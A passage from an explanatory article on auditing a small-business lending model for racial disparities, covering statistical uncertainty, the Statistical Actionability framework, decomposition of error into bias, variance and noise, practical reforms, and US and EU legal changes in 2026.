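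For the lender, the Bayesian interval is similar, at about −4 to 24 points, but the same calculation gives a probability of about 91 percent that the model does worse for Black owners. An auditor who reported only "no significant disparity" would therefore mislead the lender.

Some groups are too small for any test to help. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model refuses 90 percent of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all refused, before their test can show that the group is disadvantaged. Even under equal treatment, the model would refuse all 35 about one time in 40.

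Testing many small groups can make a fair tool look biased. The COMPAS data divide defendants into six racial groups, three age bands and two sexes, which makes 36 combinations. If an auditor tests each at the usual 5 percent level, even a fair tool will produce about two false alarms on average. Ferrara and colleagues also warn that an auditor can hide real bias by choosing the metric that makes a tool look fairest, and they urge auditors to report every metric they test.

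### Is the evidence strong enough to act on?

A test shows how uncertain a gap is, but the lender still has to decide whether to act. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a way to make that decision. They use the term "Statistical Actionability" for how far the evidence justifies intervening in a particular setting, and they consider three kinds of evidence:

- *Signal*: whether a meaningful gap is likely to exist. If the lender regards 5 points as meaningful, the Bayesian calculation gives a probability of about 77 percent that the true gap is larger than that in one direction or the other.
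- *Precision*: how narrow the interval is. Here it is nearly 30 points wide.
- *Adequacy*: whether the data include enough of the relevant people. Here there are 48.

How much evidence is enough depends on what they call the deployment context, which includes the drawbacks of acting, the harm from waiting and whether a change is easy to reverse. The result is one of four recommendations: mitigate the gap, collect more data, monitor the system or take no action. If the signal is strong but the interval is wide and the group is small, the recommendation for the lender would probably be to collect more data.

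Fan and Wang compared their rule with simpler ones in simulations, where they knew which gaps were real. They weighted missed bias more heavily than false alarms, which are unnecessary interventions.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed bias | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the size of the gap alone | 37.4% | 16.1% | 1.195 |
| Act on the confidence interval alone | 22.7% | 44.8% | 1.624 |
| Always mitigate | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.505 |
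| Statistical Actionability | 3.7% | 4.8% | 0.966 |

The average cost was 19.2 percent lower than for acting on the gap alone. It fell much less than the two error rates, probably because collecting data and monitoring avoid both errors but have their own costs. The method also worked poorly when real bias was rare. In that case, a version with calibrated thresholds cost 54.5 percent more than the best available rule because it waited too long for evidence.

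Fan and Wang then applied the calibrated rule to 38 audits of standard research datasets. Acting on the gap alone would have led to mitigation in 32 of them. The calibrated rule led to mitigation in only 8, and to collecting data in most of the others. Nobody knows which of the 38 gaps deserved a response, so this shows that the rule is more cautious but not that it is right.

Waiting for more data can also hurt applicants. If the lender gains another 48 Black borrowers who repay each year, it will take more than five years to reach 315. During that time, if the gap is real, the model will turn away about five more creditworthy Black owners a year than it would if the rates were equal. When delay could do serious harm, Fan and Wang suggest pooling data from elsewhere or taking precautions without waiting.

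A more basic limitation is that all four recommendations concern the system and its data. None involves offering different loans, reaching people who never apply, or changing the conditions that make some owners look risky. The framework could help the lender decide whether it has a gap worth taking seriously, but an institution that used it as a complete guide would miss the reforms Mitchell and colleagues had in mind.

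### What is causing the gap?

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's prediction error into three parts. **Bias**, which here has a narrower meaning than Mitchell and colleagues' statistical bias, is the error of a model that is too simple for the pattern it should learn. **Variance** is error that depends on which records the model happened to learn from. **Noise** is what remains for the best possible model that uses the available variables. If N, B and V are the average amounts of each in groups 0 and 1, the gap between the groups is

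|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

A practitioner can reduce a difference in bias with a more flexible model, a difference in variance with more training data, and a difference in noise with better variables.

Chen and colleagues tried this on census records of 32,561 people, using a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. It missed 45 percent of the high-earning women and 39 percent of the high-earning men. When they increased the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the gap in false negative rates shrank by 40 percent. They projected that this gap would fall to about 4 percentage points with unlimited data, while the gap in false positive rates would stay at about 8.

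To find out which variables might be missing, they looked for groups in which the gap between women and men was especially large. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41 percent of high-earning women but only 16 percent of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54 percent of high-earning women and 46 percent of high-earning men. The researchers suggested that the available variables may explain pay better for male managers than for female managers, so a finer breakdown of managerial jobs might help.

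They found similar patterns elsewhere. When they predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients, the error rate for cancer patients ranged from 12 to 30 percent across ethnic groups. Their model predicted book review ratings less accurately when the book's author was a woman, and they projected that more data on the less represented gender might eliminate the gap. Projections from learning curves are weaker evidence than collecting the data and retraining the model would be.

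Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can be expected to have equal errors unless it gets more information or makes worse predictions than the best possible model. This is close to what Mitchell and colleagues hoped formal analysis would show, because it means that a better model using the same variables would not equalize the errors. But adding another variable might, so better prediction could still be enough. In Hedden's coin example, the gaps between the rooms came entirely from noise, and no further variable could have helped. In real data, noise is hard to estimate, so an auditor will rarely know whether another variable would help.

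Chen and colleagues leave faulty labels and the origin of the data outside their analysis, so the lender needs to check for those separately.

| Possible cause | What to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model too simple | Does a more flexible model narrow the gap on new data? | Change the model |
| Too little training data | Does the gap shrink as the training data grow? | Collect more records |
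| Uninformative variables | Are the wrongly refused owners mostly in one type of business? | Measure something that distinguishes good risks there |
| Censored sample | Whom did loan officers turn away before the test? | Lend to some applicants they would refuse |
| Poor label | Does "default" mean the same thing for both groups? | Redefine the outcome |
| Upstream inequality | If the records are accurate, why do some owners struggle to repay? | Change the loan terms or the conditions behind the difference |

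Suppose the model relies on bank statements, and 16 of the 24 Black owners it would refuse run cash businesses, such as market stalls. The lender could ask all applicants for sales-tax returns, which might identify more of those who would repay.

Loan officers had already approved all 548 borrowers in the test, so this censored sample could understate the gap. If officers had refused another 52 Black owners who would have repaid, and the model would approve 13 of them, the true positive rate for Black owners would be 37 out of 100 instead of 24 out of 48. The confidence interval does not account for these missing applicants because it covers only chance variation.

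To check the label, the lender could read the files of 50 recorded defaulters from each group. It might find that officers gave white owners more extensions, so Black owners who paid late but in full were recorded as defaulters and are missing from the 48. The lender could then count a loan as repaid if the borrower eventually repaid it in full.

If the records are sound, Black owners may have more trouble repaying because they started with less savings and one bad month can put them out of business. A better model would predict this trouble more accurately without preventing it. A grace period or a city grant for new businesses might prevent some of it. Several of these causes can operate at once, and with so few Black owners in the test, the lender may not be able to tell how much each contributes.

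### Looking beyond the model

Mitchell and colleagues end their review with practical advice, illustrated with pretrial release. They would start by stating the goal. If the lender's goal is to finance as many viable businesses as it can afford to, the gap in true positive rates may not be its biggest problem. Closing the gap would mean approving about 5 more of the 48 Black owners, but the model would refuse 224 of the 548 owners in the test, all of whom repaid. The lender has good reason to ask why the model turns away so many good customers of both races, though it can't approve everyone, since some applicants would default.

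The next step is to ask how people come to be scored. The review mentions research on discrimination that happens before people apply for a loan. If 200 Black owners enquired last year and only the 80 whom staff encouraged went on to apply, a test of the model would miss the other 120. The lender could compare enquiries with applications and look at where it advertises.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest expanding the set of possible decisions. The lender could offer a smaller first loan to an applicant it is unsure about, or let a seasonal business pay more in summer and less in winter. It could also track business survival as an outcome alongside repayment, because an owner may repay a loan by selling the van she needs for work.

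Practitioners would document how the data were collected, sampled, measured and processed, and how well the model performs overall and for each subgroup. This record can be more useful if the model is simple. Some simple models add up points for each characteristic, so a business owner who was refused a loan could see that she lost points for having no bank statements and offer her till receipts instead.

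Finally, Mitchell and colleagues consider it crucial to involve the people affected, from framing the problem to evaluating the result. They cite the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which calls for community input on pretrial tools and regular checks by independent data scientists. The lender could invite Black business owners, including some who never applied, to help choose the goal before it calculates any metrics. They might tell the lender that its collateral requirement keeps more people from getting loans than the model would.

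### Who can act on the result?

Fan and Wang cite a 2022 study in which Madaio and colleagues found that teams comparing a system's performance across groups routinely get stuck deciding which metric to trust, which groups to examine and how much data is enough.

Software is available for the calculations, but of the 62 open-source tools that Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025) collected in *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, developers were still actively maintaining only 32 percent in 2024. They report that real-world use remains limited and that many practitioners don't know the tools exist. They sort the tools' methods for reducing bias by whether they change the data before training, the training itself or the model's output. All three kinds change the predictions, so a practitioner who chooses from that list will change the predictions whatever caused the gap.

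There seems to be much less research on who has the authority to act on an audit. At the lender, a data scientist could probably retrain the model, but only senior managers could approve a grace period or loans to people the company would normally refuse, and nobody there controls how much savings owners start with. In Amsterdam, data scientists reweighted the welfare model, but it took an alderman to end the pilot.

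The lender could at least decide in advance who will receive the audit results and what that person is allowed to change. If only the data scientists receive them, a problem with the loan terms will probably lead to a request for a better model.

### What does the law allow?

The lender can't run this audit unless it knows each owner's race. American rules generally prohibit lenders from asking about race, with exceptions that include home loans. A 2010 law requires lenders to collect data on small-business applications, but under a rule the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau revised in 2026, they don't have to comply until January 1, 2028.

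Without such data, lenders often estimate race from names and addresses, which can make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a quarter of the owners whom the lender classifies as Black are actually white, and these errors are unrelated to who gets approved. A true gap of 10 points would then appear to be about 7.5.

European law treats ethnicity as a special category of personal data. Amendments to the EU's AI Act that took effect on July 27, 2026 extended the legal basis for using such data when strictly necessary to find and reduce bias, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The law firm DLA Piper explains that providers of high-risk systems must first show other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. Synthetic records can't show which real customers a model would refuse, so an audit like this one might qualify. Anonymised records might be enough,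 though 48 business owners in one town could be easy to identify.

Privacy advocates dislike the change. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists the processing of special-category data among the areas where the amendments weaken or complicate safeguards. The conflict between auditing and privacy is real, because the people an audit is meant to protect may also have the most to fear from a file that records their ethnicity.

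Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also delayed the Act's duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Those duties include identifying and reducing risks to fundamental rights, so European lenders may eventually have to look for gaps that American federal regulators have stopped pursuing.

In the United States, the main change came on April 22, 2026, when the CFPB amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *12 CFR Part 1002* states that the amendment removed the "effects test" and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Disparate impact means that a policy which never mentions race still harms one racial group more, without an adequate business reason. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing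 such claims. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that lenders can still face them under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. Claims over business loans would mostly fall under state law.

The same rule restricts what a lender can do about a gap. Special purpose credit programmes let lenders design loans for groups with poor access to credit, which is one way to respond to upstream inequality. Creditors may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* concludes that this practically ends such programmes at for-profit lenders. In August, seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged these programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). Some banks had already closed theirs (Place, 2026, *Banks ended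 aid to minority borrowers before official ban*).

The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, but a lawsuit in Washington, D.C., seeks to have it struck down. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed another lawsuit on October 29. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes this second case from the plaintiffs' side. Its plaintiffs also object that the rule narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, which had stopped lenders from choosing not to advertise or open branches in Black neighbourhoods.

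For now, the lender would take a serious legal risk if it set a lower cut-off for Black owners or offered a grace period only to them. It could more safely accept sales-tax returns from every applicant and offer a grace period to any owner with little savings. It would still need data on race to find out whether these changes helped Black owners.
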